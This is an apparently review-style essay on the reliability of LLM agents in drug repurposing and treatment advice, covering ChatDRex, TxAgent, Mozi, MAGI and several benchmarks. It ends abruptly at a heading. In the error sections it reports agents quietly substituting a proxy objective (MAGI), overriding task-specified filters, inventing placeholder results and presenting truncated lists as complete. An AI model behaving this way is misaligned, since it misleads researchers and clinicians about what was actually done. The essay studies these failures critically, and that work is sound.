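# Safety and reliability of LLM agents in drug discovery and clinical decision support

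## What the tools do and what assurance means

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to plan steps, call software or databases, interpret the results and choose what to do next. In the past few years, researchers have built agents that search drug databases, run genetic analyses, suggest new uses for old medicines and recommend treatments for individual patients. Anyone who acts on an agent's output needs assurance, which is the evidence and controls that justify relying on a system for a stated use.

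*The next paradigm in bioinformatics* (Branda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical agent into four parts: a planner that splits a goal into smaller tasks, connections to outside tools, a memory, and a self-checking step that looks for inconsistencies. The tool connections distinguish an agent from an ordinary chatbot, which answers from what it learned in training. An agent can send a tool call, which is a request to an outside program or database, such as a drug-interaction lookup.

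*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model uses a library of scientific tools that the group maintains at Harvard Medical School. Every tool comes with a plain-language description, a list of the inputs it accepts and the form of its output. The model receives that description as text. To use the tool, it writes a short structured message containing the tool's name and the inputs. One tool, for example, takes a drug's name and fetches its active ingredients from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text. The lookup itself involves no language model, but the model chooses the lookup, words the input and reads the result.

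### A repurposing question in ChatDRex

Drug repurposing means finding a new medical use for an existing drug. It can save years because earlier studies have already established how safe and tolerable the drug is, at least at the original doses and in the original patient population. Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex*, built a chat interface to an established method for finding candidates. The method looks for drugs that act on the proteins made by disease genes, or on proteins that interact with them, because such drugs might affect the disease.

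ChatDRex is built on NeDRex, a platform whose core is a knowledge graph, a database that links genes, proteins, diseases and drugs by their known relations, such as a drug acting on a protein. A planning agent passes the user's question to specialised agents in up to six steps, and a final agent writes the reply. The published examples include a complete run on Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder caused by a fault in the *HTT* gene.

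The user first asked which genes are associated with the disease. The knowledge-graph agent breaks a question like this into parts, matches each part to entries in the graph (so that a variant spelling still finds the right disease) and writes a database query. The reply listed *HTT* and four others: two dopamine receptors, a glucose transporter and a protein that packages dopamine and related chemicals inside nerve cells.

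The next request was for the "disease module", the cluster of connected genes that together drive the illness. ChatDRex passed the five genes to DIAMOnD, an algorithm that works on a map of which proteins interact with which. DIAMOnD adds one protein to the group at a time, choosing the one whose links to the group are least likely to be due to chance, given how many links that protein has overall. It returned twenty candidate genes. Another tool, DIGEST, compared those twenty with random sets of genes and found that they had more in common than chance would explain, with p-values of 0.019 for shared biological processes and 0.001 for shared pathways. This comparison tests whether the genes are related to one another, not whether they are related to Huntington's.

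The user then asked which existing drugs could target the module. ChatDRex ran TrustRank, an algorithm originally published as a way to filter web spam. TrustRank assigns "trust" to the module's proteins and spreads it along the network's links, so drugs close to many of those proteins collect the most. ChatDRex returned ten drugs, each listed by its accession number in DrugBank, a public drug database. DB00289 ranked highest with a score of 0.0006983, followed by DB00472 with 0.0005435. These scores reflect a drug's position in the network, not the probability that it works, so a drug that made the disease worse could score just as high.

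Last, the user asked for research on these drugs. ChatDRex has an agent that turns such a request into three narrower searches of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. The reply misidentified DB00289 as nivolumab and DB00472 as pembrolizumab, both cancer immunotherapies, and included several paragraphs on tumour trials. According to DrugBank's *Atomoxetine* and *Fluoxetine* entries, DB00289 is atomoxetine, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and DB00472 is fluoxetine, the antidepressant best known as Prozac. The most readable part of the run is therefore about two drugs that are not in the ranking. ChatDRex uses another language model to compare the final text, paragraph by paragraph, with what came before, but the wrong names still appear in the published example.

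Süwer and colleagues tested whether the system picked the right tool using 400 questions, 100 for each of four analysis tools. It chose correctly every time for DIAMOnD and TrustRank and 87% of the time for DIGEST, though the questions contained keywords pointing to the intended tool. On 174 knowledge-graph questions, its F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous results, was 0.74 out of a possible 1. Human experts accepted 68% of its written summaries of DIGEST results. The team did not test the literature search, on the ground that Semantic Scholar is a well-established service. That is a fair reason to trust the search engine but a poor one to trust what a language model writes about the search results, which is where the Huntington's run went wrong.

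Validation means testing whether a system performs well enough for its stated use, and evidence for one use may not support another. These figures are decent evidence that a person can operate NeDRex by typing requests in English. They do not show whether the ten drugs are good candidates for Huntington's disease, because the evaluation did not test that.

### A treatment question in TxAgent

A clinician starts from a patient who already has a diagnosis, and usually has other conditions and takes other medicines. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, built an agent for questions about such patients. It combines a fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with 211 tools. Many of the tools search FDA drug labels, the official prescribing information for each approved medicine. Others use Open Targets, which links drugs to diseases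 and proteins, and a standard catalogue of disease signs and symptoms. Those 211 tools were the start of ToolUniverse, a library that had passed 600 tools by October 2025, according to *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025), and had passed 2,700 by July 2026.

In one worked case, TxAgent has to determine whether a patient who takes Prozac for major depression can also take Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disorder called WHIM syndrome. It first uses a separate search model to pick suitable tools, because 211 tool descriptions are too many to give the main model at once. It then makes two calls together, one for Xolremdi's approved uses and one for its contraindications, the circumstances in which, according to the label, a drug should not be used. Xolremdi is approved for WHIM syndrome, but it is contraindicated with any drug that the body relies on CYP2D6 to clear. CYP2D6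 is a liver enzyme that breaks down many medicines, and Xolremdi blocks it.

This contraindication covers a class of drugs, so the agent still has to find out whether Prozac belongs to it. A third call, for drug interactions, confirms that it does, because the enzyme CYP2D6 breaks Prozac down. Prozac also blocks CYP2D6. Taking the two drugs together would raise the level of Prozac in the blood and, because both block the enzyme, could raise the level of other medicines that depend on it. TxAgent concludes that the combination is unsuitable and prints its thoughts, calls and results with the answer so that a reader can check each one. Checking is useful here because the trace gives a mechanism that fits the label, while Gao and colleagues reverse it in their paper's closing discussion, where Prozac alters the breakdown of Xolremdi. A doctor deciding which drug to change would want to know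 which version is right.

TxAgent takes account of the patient's other conditions in the same way. In another case, the patient has high blood pressure and second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical signalling that some blood-pressure drugs can worsen. TxAgent retrieves ten drugs for high blood pressure, searches the labels for those that list AV block as a contraindication, removes two and describes the other eight, leaving the doctor to choose among them. When a 70-year-old with schizophrenia asks about the maximum dose of a new drug, Cobenfy, the agent finds the lower limit for older patients and the reason for it, a higher risk of urinary retention.

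TxAgent works only from text that somebody types. It cannot read health records, scans or laboratory systems, so it cannot take a failing kidney into account unless somebody mentions it. On 456 multiple-choice treatment questions, which its makers generated from the labels of drugs approved in 2024, TxAgent was right 75.0% of the time when it had to write an answer before seeing the options. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes ATHENA-R1, a newer agent trained to use 212 tools. ATHENA-R1 scored 82.9% on the same questions when a different model, GPT-5, matched its written answers to the options, but 74.8% when it did its own matching, as TxAgent had. With the same method, then, both agents got about one question in four wrong.

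Access to tools also doesn't ensure that a model uses them well. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 optional access to the same library, it called a tool in only 1% of the cases and did worse than it had without tools.

### One list, two users

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives information or recommendations to help decide a patient's care. TxAgent is a research system, but a doctor who typed in the Prozac question before writing a prescription would be using it as CDS. Whether medical device law applies, however, depends largely on a product's intended use, which is the purpose, users and patients its maker has in mind. Süwer and colleagues present ChatDRex as a way for both researchers and clinicians to "identify potential treatment options".

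Those two readers are in very different positions. A researcher with a ranked list looks the drugs up, reads about them and tries a few on cells. Most bad leads are dropped at that stage, after some weeks of work and some expense. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatInvent, an agent that chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca use to design molecules and plan how to make them. The chemists work in a cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing compounds, so they would test a poor suggestion in the laboratory long before it could reach a patient. He, Lai and colleagues still want rules to ensure that people validate, document and review the outputs. Such rules are useful even in a laboratory, since experiments expose a false lead but can't recover a good drug that the agent left off the list.

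A clinician can act on an answer within the hour. Only the doctor, and perhaps a pharmacist, can catch a mistake before it affects the patient. If both miss it, the first evidence of the mistake is the patient's reaction.

Years of trials and an approval separate the two settings when a molecule is new, but a repurposed drug is already in the pharmacy. Off-label use means prescribing an approved drug for a use its approval does not cover. Doctors in the United States and many other countries may lawfully do this, and they often have good reasons, especially in rare diseases with no approved treatment. It also means that a research hypothesis can become a prescription without further trials or approval. Both drugs at the top of the Huntington's list, atomoxetine and fluoxetine, are on the market. A neurologist could give a Huntington's patient fluoxetine for major depression and stay within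 its approved uses. Giving the same patient atomoxetine to treat the Huntington's itself, because it came first in a network ranking, would be off-label. The neurologist could do so the day the list appeared, working from the same list a laboratory would use to plan its next experiment.

Branda and colleagues argue that agents in drug discovery and in the clinic must meet stricter requirements than those of ordinary benchmarks, including answers that stay stable when the input changes slightly, well-calibrated estimates of uncertainty and evidence that others can verify. They apply these requirements to both settings together, which is too coarse because a drug list produced in one setting can be used in the other. It is more useful to consider each context of use, a term from drug regulation for the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering a defined question. "Which of these ten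 drugs should we try first on cultured nerve cells?" is one context of use. "Should this patient take atomoxetine for Huntington's disease?" is another, even if the same software produced the same ranking for both.

The evidence a tool needs therefore depends on how its output will be used. For the cell experiment, it may be enough that the drugs are correctly named and that the method has picked useful candidates more often than chance in the past, because the experiment will test the candidates. The prescription needs evidence that a known dose of the drug helps people with the disease, without undue harm to someone with this patient's other conditions and medicines. A network ranking contains none of this evidence. An agent like TxAgent could supply some of it by looking up contraindications and interactions, but its main source is the drug label, which does not establish the benefit of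 a use that the regulator never approved.

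## How errors enter and spread through an agent's work

ChatDRex misnamed drugs in the last step of its run on Huntington's disease, so a reader could correct the answer by looking up the accession numbers. An error at the first step does more damage. If ChatDRex had started from the wrong gene, the disease module, drug ranking and literature summary would all have been about the wrong biology, even though every tool would have run normally.

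### Wrong names and missing records

An agent first has to work out which gene, drug or disease the user means. Databases often have several names for the same thing. The gene CD274, for example, is also called PD-L1 and B7-H1. Many genes also produce several versions of a protein, called isoforms, which can differ in length and function.

*TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system at Roche that drafts target safety assessments, which are reports on the harm a drug might do by acting on a particular protein. The agent must find the equivalent protein in each animal species that toxicologists might use for testing. Across 22 past projects, the researchers could compare 124 of the agent's choices with those of human experts. In 17 cases (14%), the agent had picked a substantively different protein sequence. In several of these, it had written in its reasoning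 that the candidate was probably the wrong isoform but accepted it anyway. The choice matters because the assessment helps a company decide which animals to test the drug in.

Fluent text does not show that a model has identified a molecule correctly. In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala (2026) had three small models describe acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. One of them, Llama 3.1, identified it as formaldehyde, yet its text received a perfect grammar score.

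Even with the right name, an agent may receive only part of the record. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, the library that grew out of TxAgent's tools. They define a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without adequately warning the agent or user. A language model proposed likely faults from each resource's documentation, an agent ran queries to test for them, and two of the team checked the results by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, covering 15 databases and other resources. This 46% rate does not estimate how often ordinary queries fail, because the tests targeted suspected faults.

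Most of these failures arose before the agent had anything to interpret. The team traced 52 to the programming interfaces that other software uses to query the databases, and 25 to the ToolUniverse code that passes along queries and results. With EMDB, a database of molecular structures from electron microscopy, the interface capped the number of results, and the agent presented the partial list as complete. With ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, a missing filter led the agent to include trials that did not fit the request. ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease, marks which laboratories' submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. ToolUniverse dropped that mark, so an agent could not tell which submissions counted.

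A record can also be complete but out of date. A stored copy of a drug label, for instance, lacks any contraindication that the regulator added after the copy was made.

### Wrong tools and wrong settings

An agent with the right records can still run the wrong analysis. In *Mozi*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked their own drug discovery agent and several others to design new molecules that block LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Biomni, a general biomedical agent, instead searched the web and returned rasagiline, an existing Parkinson's drug.

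Wrong settings are often harder to notice than a wrong tool. When Mozi ran on openly available models, it frequently misnamed a tool's inputs, supplied the wrong type of data or added parameters that did not exist. Software often rejects such calls, which exposes the mistake, but a valid setting that is wrong for the task produces a normal-looking result. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) found agents replacing the statistical filters a task specified with their own. In a study of gene activity, a looser filter gives a longer list of genes, and any later search for affected pathways starts from that list. For every system tested in *OmicsBench*, the most common failure was an answer with far too many or far too few results.

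### Predictions outside the applicability domain

Many tools predict a value instead of looking it up. For example, a model that predicts how well a molecule dissolves is trained on molecules whose solubility chemists have measured. Its applicability domain is the range of inputs for which its accuracy has been established. The model still returns a number for inputs outside that range, and that number looks no different from its other predictions.

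Llompart, Guner and colleagues encountered this problem while studying an agent called MAGI (*From Benchmark to Bench*, October 2026). MAGI works on lead optimization, the stage at which chemists modify a promising molecule to make it more potent, more soluble or otherwise more suitable as a drug. Its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets the objectives, calls prediction tools, interprets the results and revises the strategy.

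The team replayed nine past campaigns, four from GSK, four from Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca, while hiding the compounds that the companies' chemists went on to make. In the Sanofi projects, the team hid compounds from after a cutoff date. For factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting, the prediction models could be trained on 803 compounds from before 28 July 2004, but not on the 212 that came later. In the GSK projects, they gave MAGI a starting molecule and measured data on four related molecules, and hid the rest of the published series.

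MAGI generated molecules by two routes. On one, Claude wrote new chemical structures itself. On the other, it set up and ran REINVENT 4, a specialised molecule generator, and chose from a pool of roughly 29,000 to 205,000 candidates per campaign. Each campaign lasted five rounds and each round ended with a shortlist of about five molecules. The same prediction tools scored both routes. MAGI converts each predicted property into a desirability *d* between 0 and 1, gives it a weight *w*, and combines them:

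D = (d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂ × …)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + …))

Because the formula multiplies the properties, a molecule with a desirability of 0 on any weighted property scores 0 overall. An error in one prediction therefore directly affects which molecules are chosen.

Claude's own proposals stayed close to the chemistry it had seen. REINVENT explored more widely but took four to nine times as many operations. Based on predicted values, six of the nine campaigns reached their main goal by at least one route.

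One of the three that fell short was a GSK campaign to improve kinetic solubility, which chemists measure by diluting a concentrated solution of the compound into a water-based buffer. The prediction model's training data stopped at about 200 micromoles per litre. GSK's starting molecule already reached 330, and the goal was about 1,300, far above any value in the training data. MAGI's usual test for the applicability domain checks whether a molecule's structure resembles those in the training data, so a molecule can pass even when the target solubility is outside the range of that data.

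During the run, the agent began pursuing thermodynamic solubility on its own. This is the amount that dissolves once the mixture has settled. The model for this property was more accurate, accounting for 70% of the variation in known measurements against 48% for kinetic solubility, and the agent's proposals improved on it. Llompart and colleagues call thermodynamic solubility a proxy in their main text, and explain in the supplement that the official goal stayed fixed while the agent treated the substitute as a secondary objective. Neither route reached the official goal. A chemist might well make the same switch, but a chart of thermodynamic solubility would look like success to anyone who had missed the change. MAGI saves a numbered version of its objectives each time it revises them, so a reviewer can find the switch.

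Llompart and colleagues conclude that success depended on the prediction models rather than the route. The solubility campaign supports this, as does the one on renin, a protein that helps control blood pressure. The renin model's ranking of the hidden compounds agreed only weakly with their measured potency (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect). Two other campaigns fit the conclusion less well. The model for MMP-8, an enzyme that breaks down collagen, ranked hidden compounds better than the renin model did, yet that campaign also missed its goal. In a GSK campaign on permeability, REINVENT reached the goal while Claude's proposals did not, so the route mattered. The model in that campaign predicted passage through a layer of intestinal cells, whereas GSK had measured passage through an artificial membrane, so a campaign could "succeed" on a rough stand-in for the property GSK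 cared about. It is safer to conclude that neither route can make up for a poor prediction model, because every choice of molecule depends on the model's scores.

The team also ran a blinded test with four chemists and 28 questions. In twelve questions, the chemists saw one of MAGI's molecules beside a similar compound from the hidden set and had to pick the AI's. They did no better than chance. In eleven, they chose which candidate to test next and showed no preference for either of MAGI's routes or for the real compounds. In the other five, they judged MAGI's explanations of how structure affects a molecule's properties and found them broadly plausible but incomplete. The first twelve questions produced at most 48 answers, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Nobody made or measured MAGI's proposed molecules, and a molecule that looks like a chemist's work may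 still fail in the laboratory.

The team ran each condition once, with one language model and no comparison with fixed objectives, so it is unclear how much the agent's revisions helped. The cutoffs also applied only to the data the team supplied. GSK published its four series in 2020 and 2021, so Claude's training data may have included the "hidden" compounds.

### Missing results and unsupported conclusions

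A tool can fail without reporting an error. AMPSphere is a database of peptides that might kill bacteria. Its website gives the predicted probability that each peptide will also destroy red blood cells, but an audit by Singh and colleagues found that its programming interface omits this. An agent choosing peptides for a laboratory to make would receive a normal reply without the safety information. The audit also found that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a database being offline, but often did not mention that a list might have been cut short.

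How an agent handles a missing result matters as much as the fact that it is missing. In Mozi's trial run on sepsis, the docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, crashed on several molecules. Mozi recorded the crashes and carried on, but it also moved those molecules down the ranking, as if the crashes were evidence against them. MAGI leaves a missing prediction blank, never fills it with the language model's own estimate, and does not count it as meeting the goal. The worst response is to invent a result. In OmicsBench, made-up or placeholder output accounted for 20% of the failure labels for Grok 4.3 and at most 7% for any other system.

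An error can also enter at the last step, when an agent interprets its data. The agent that Singh and colleagues tested received valid data from ChIP-Atlas, a collection of data on where proteins attach to DNA, but described the score for each site as a general confidence rating. The score is −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q measures how likely the site is to be a false positive. A score of 50 therefore means a Q of 0.00001, which is strong evidence, but a reader who took it as a general confidence rating could easily think it was middling.

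Citations have a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentences in Roche's draft safety reports by type of support. When a single agent wrote the whole report, only about 90% of the factual sentences in the later sections had support. The figure was higher when a separate agent wrote each section using a summary of the earlier findings. The measure is lenient because it counts common knowledge as support, and a sentence with a source can still be wrong.

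Corrections can introduce new errors. In twelve trials, an expert asked the Roche system to improve part of a report, and a reviewer judged all 470 sentences that changed. About 73% improved and 5% got worse, either by gaining a factual error or by losing correct information. When the expert asked the system to make sections consistent with one another, 14% of the changed sentences got worse.

### The arithmetic of a twelve-step chain

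Suppose a task has twelve necessary steps, each of which is right 98% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so an error at one step does not change the odds at another. The chance that all twelve steps are right is:

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

About 78% of runs contain no errors. An error at step two might make step three almost certain to fail, but that does not lower the 78%, because that run already contained an error.

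In practice, steps often share a cause of error. One misread disease name can spoil every later step, and a model that misunderstands a unit may do so every time. Suppose each of twelve steps is right 98% of the time, a shared cause spoils all twelve in 1% of runs, and the remaining errors are independent. About 88% of runs are then right throughout. That figure could be as high as 98% if all the errors had one shared cause, or as low as 76% if no two errors ever fell in the same run, because the twelve 2% chances of error would then add up to 24%.

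When errors share a cause, fully correct runs are more common, but the bad runs are worse. The steps in a bad run may all agree because they depend on the same mistake.

A check helps if it finds errors and the agent then fixes them. If a check after each step corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step drops from 2% to 0.2% and about 98% of runs succeed. If it corrects only half, about 89% succeed. If a single check at the end instead catches nine in ten faulty runs and passes all the good ones, about 2% of runs are wrong and undetected, and someone has to repeat or discard another 19%.

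All of this assumes that the check does not depend on the mistake it is meant to catch. The Roche system has a filter that rejects any animal protein whose length differs from the human one by more than 20%. In one project the agent had chosen the wrong human isoform, which was much too long, so the filter, working as designed, rejected the correct animal protein twice, once from each of two databases. A second language model that reads the first one's summary instead of the original record has the same weakness.

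### Error rates in long analyses

No real task has twelve equally reliable steps, so the arithmetic can't predict how often an agent will fail. In two 2026 benchmarks on analyses of biological data, agents failed much more than 22% of the time.

In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies and instructions on which methods to use. The tasks called for 138 results, such as tables of genes whose activity differed between two groups. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep its main biological meaning, a threshold the team set with experts' help. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, so on average about half of its results in a task failed.

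Some of those failures were not errors of analysis. Claude Opus 5, for example, lost marks on three tasks because it formatted files incorrectly. Published results can also be wrong. The instructions told the agents which analyses to run, an advantage that a researcher's assistant might not have.

The pass rate was 0.30 for results one step from the raw data, 0.44 for those two steps away and 0.24 for those three or more away. The fall after the second step is consistent with errors building up. The rise from the first step to the second suggests that the type of analysis matters too, since some first steps involve processing very large files, and models scored only 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data. The lowest-scoring attempts were about twice as likely as the average attempt to stop too early or to get stuck repeating a failed action.

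OmicsBench gives an agent an analysis one step at a time within a single session, much as a scientist might. Shaked and Nagisetty ran 12 models three times on each of its 97 tasks, which have 662 steps in total. Average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1. On steps that weren't multiple-choice, and so were harder to pass by guessing, only 15% to 24% of answers scored at least 0.7 on the first attempt. Every model did worse on steps that used its earlier answers.

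In a second version of the test, the agent learned when an answer had scored below 0.7 and could try again, up to three attempts in total. This raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13, and the share of answers reaching 0.7 rose to between 22% and 34%. A reliable check therefore helps, but most answers still scored below 0.7 even though the agent knew they needed correction. The feedback came from an answer key, which a researcher with new data does not have.

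### Mozi's restrictions and staged workflows

Mozi is designed to prevent errors by limiting what its agents can do. A supervisor agent plans the work and passes each step to a worker agent. In normal use, ordinary program code removes tools from a worker's list according to its role, so a worker that searches the literature cannot start a computationally intensive docking run. A language model might ignore a written instruction not to use a tool, but it cannot call one that the code has removed.

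Longer jobs follow fixed workflows with four stages: choosing a target protein, finding molecules that bind to it, developing variants of the best ones, and optimising those variants. Code checks the data passed between steps. Before docking, for instance, it checks that the protein file is in the standard format and that no parts of the structure are missing. The workflow also pauses at set points so that a scientist can approve or reject the results, correct a setting, or return to an earlier stage. In a trial run on Parkinson's disease, an expert used one of these pauses to overrule the software's choice of binding site.

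These controls would stop a badly formatted file or a forbidden tool call, but not a correctly formatted file for the wrong isoform. Cao and colleagues give that file as an example of an early mistake that makes all the later work worthless. Only the scientist at the checkpoint could catch the mistake.

The test results are modest. On PharmaBench, a set of 88 tasks that the team put together, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks and 6 of 26 multiple-choice questions right when it ran on the larger of two Qwen3 models. Biomni got 20 and 4 with the same model. With the smaller model, Mozi got 25 and 2, and Biomni got 23 and 1. On 28 difficult drug discovery questions, Mozi's best score was 6 and Biomni's was 5, but they used different models. These tests compare whole systems, so they cannot show whether the restrictions caused the gains. Most of the tasks are also single predictions or questions,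 while the staged workflows are meant for long jobs.

The evidence on long jobs comes from three complete runs, on Crohn's disease, Parkinson's disease and sepsis. Each took less than 50 minutes and produced molecules with good predicted scores, which no laboratory has confirmed. Cao and colleagues report that Mozi tends to repeat a tool call that has just failed, struggles to choose from a very long list of tools, and can make different decisions from identical inputs. These limitations contradict the claim in their abstract that Mozi's safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation".

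### Measuring answers, steps and repeated runs

A benchmark that grades only the final answer can give credit for a lucky guess and does little to show where a run went wrong. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) therefore also covers the intermediate steps of routine bioinformatics analyses and tests whether agents cope with controlled changes to a task. The final answer still needs grading, because an agent can do every step correctly and give a poor answer.

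Zheng and colleagues tested reproducibility by having the Roche system write ten separate reports on each of 35 drug targets, then comparing the safety findings in every pair of reports on the same target. For most of the 15 types of toxicity, more than three-quarters of the findings in one report had a match in the other. Agreement was close to complete for liver and blood toxicity, and lower for hormonal and immune effects, where there is less evidence and the terms are vaguer. A reader who sees only one report on immune effects could miss findings that another run would have included.

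Running an agent several times will expose unstable answers, but not a mistake it makes every time. In OmicsBench, the three runs of a task usually got similar scores, even though the scores were low.

Written answers are harder to grade than numbers or gene lists, and experts have little time, so developers often use another language model to grade them. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) compared such graders with people on answers from ChatInvent, AstraZeneca's agent for designing molecules. Five experts and four language models scored 30 answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the agent kept to its intended role. The experts also scored five answers twice, and gave the same mark 82% of the time.

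The experts agreed with one another fairly well on completeness, with a kappa of 0.63. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. On the other three criteria, kappa was between 0.12 and 0.27, so a grader had hardly any shared human standard to match.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the experts' majority verdict. It was stricter than the experts in all seven disagreements about completeness and more generous in all four about clarity. It even rated an answer that contained only an error message as clear, because graders were instructed to judge clarity separately from content. The team then gave the grader 20 of the experts' scored answers as examples and tested it on the other ten. Its alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a scale that gives half credit for a near miss. On ten answers with four scores each, that gain is equivalent to about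 five near misses becoming exact matches, so it is weak evidence that the examples helped.

The team used this improved grader on 70 further questions. ChatInvent made the right tool calls 90% of the time, but the grader rated only 43% of its answers complete. Of the 63 answers with fully correct tool calls, 33 were incomplete. Most often, the agent had generated the molecules but left out the location of the file containing them. A test of tool calls alone would have missed these omissions. However, none of the grader's four criteria covers whether the chemistry is correct.

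## How a drug repurposing suggestion is tested

An agent can call every tool correctly and still suggest a drug that has no effect on the disease. Researchers therefore run a series of tests, starting with cheap checks against past discoveries and ending with trials in patients. They use the first three tests below to evaluate the tool that makes the suggestions, and the other four to evaluate a single drug.

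| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery of known uses | The tool ranks accepted treatments above other drugs | Whether it can find anything new |
| Prediction of uses discovered after a cutoff date | The tool could have pointed to some uses before researchers established them | Whether its current suggestions work |
| Comparison with simple baselines | The tool does better than a cheap rule | Whether it does well enough to be useful |
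| Cell experiments | The drug changes cells at a known concentration | Whether the change would help a patient at a tolerable dose |
| Animal studies | The drug has an effect in a whole body | Whether the human disease responds the same way |
| Patient-record studies | People who took the drug fared better than similar people who didn't | Whether the drug was the reason |
| Randomised trials | The drug caused the improvement, at that dose and in those patients | Rare harms, and effects in other patients |

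A repurposed drug can skip some testing steps because people already take it. Researchers may therefore move from a computer's suggestion to a trial within weeks.

### Tests against past discoveries

The easiest test checks whether a tool ranks accepted treatments above other drugs. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (Himmelstein et al., 2017) reports this test for a method that, like NeDRex, works on a graph of drugs, genes and diseases. Given one true treatment and one other drug–disease pair, the method scored the true treatment higher 97% of the time when the treatments came from the set it had learned from. The figure fell to 86% for treatments from a separate catalogue, and to 70% for drugs in clinical trials for the disease. Part of the drop to 70% does not reflect errors in the method, because many drugs in trials turn out not to work.

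A harder test sets a cutoff date, gives the tool only earlier information, and compares its suggestions with uses that researchers established later. With a language model, it is hard to keep the later answers out, a problem called leakage. Suppose someone tells an agent to ignore everything after 2019 and predict which arthritis drug would help people with COVID-19. The model's training data almost certainly includes reports that baricitinib helped, and the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The agent's literature search may also retrieve the paper that announced the discovery. Databases can leak the answer too, for instance if a curator linked a protein to a disease because a drug acting on that protein had worked. Trial registrations and conference abstracts often appear years before the final paper, so blocking that paper isn't enough.

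A well-known result from Google's Co-Scientist may be partly due to leakage. Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models to propose and rank research hypotheses. It suggested to the microbiologist José Penadés that bacteria might be hijacking fragments of DNA from the viruses that infect them, an idea that Penadés's team said would have saved them years of work. According to ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post relaying a *New Scientist* report, Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same team that contained a version of the hypothesis.

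A fair test applies the cutoff date to the model's training data, the search index and every database. Outsiders can rarely check the training data because developers seldom publish it. A cleaner method is to publish the tool's suggestions now and wait to see whether they work, although that can take years.

Even a score free of leakage needs a baseline for comparison. Well-studied drugs have more links in a knowledge graph, so a network method can score well by favouring popular drugs. One simple baseline therefore ranks drugs by how many papers mention them. Another suggests every drug in the same class as an accepted treatment. For an agent, the obvious comparisons are the same language model without tools and a specialist with a search engine and a few hours. If the agent does no better than these baselines, its more elaborate reasoning hasn't improved the results.

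### Why most flagged drugs fail

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false leads when few drugs work. Suppose 10 of 2,000 existing drugs would help with a disease. A tool that flags 80% of the drugs that work (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of those that don't (its specificity) would flag 8 drugs that work and about 100 that don't.

Working drugs flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8

Useless drugs flagged: 1,990 × 0.05 = 99.5

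The tool flags about 108 drugs, of which 8 (7%) work. This success rate is about 15 times better than picking at random from all 2,000. But a laboratory that can test only ten of the 108, chosen at random, has about a 55% chance of including at least one that works.

With 99% specificity, the list would shrink to about 28 drugs, of which 8 (29%) work. Ten random picks from it would include about three working drugs, and almost certainly at least one. Perfect sensitivity would help far less, because with specificity still at 95%, the list would contain all ten working drugs among about 110, or only 9%.

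A benchmark can hide this problem by including a higher proportion of drugs that work. If half the drugs in a test set work, 94% of the first tool's flags are correct, even though the tool itself is unchanged. Many tools rank drugs instead of flagging them. The top-ranked drugs may be more likely to work than the rest, but researchers have to show this for each tool.

### Language models as judges

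A language model can shorten a list of 108 drugs by reading the literature on each one and rejecting the weak candidates. *Accelerating Drug Repurposing with AI* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude-3, Gemini-2 and DeepSeek in this role. The researchers tried ten ways of wording the instructions, then ran the best combinations on 10 benchmark cases and 30 hypotheses derived from biological pathways. Structured instructions improved accuracy, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek were the most reliable.

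The models had significantly higher accuracy, precision (the share of accepted hypotheses that are correct) and F1 scores on the benchmark cases than on the pathway cases. Recall (sensitivity) was similar in both groups, so the models recognised good hypotheses about equally often, but a larger share of the pathway hypotheses they accepted was wrong. This is a bad weakness in a filter, because a tool like ChatDRex produces hypotheses from pathways and networks, and most of those hypotheses are likely to be false.

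Some of the gap may come from the test itself. Precision depends on how many good hypotheses each group contains, as the calculation above shows. With only ten benchmark cases, each one counts for ten percentage points of accuracy. If those cases were famous repurposing successes, the models may have reproduced answers from their training data. A judge that reads papers can only check whether the literature supports a link, so a promising drug that nobody has studied for the disease may look the same as a useless one.

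### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

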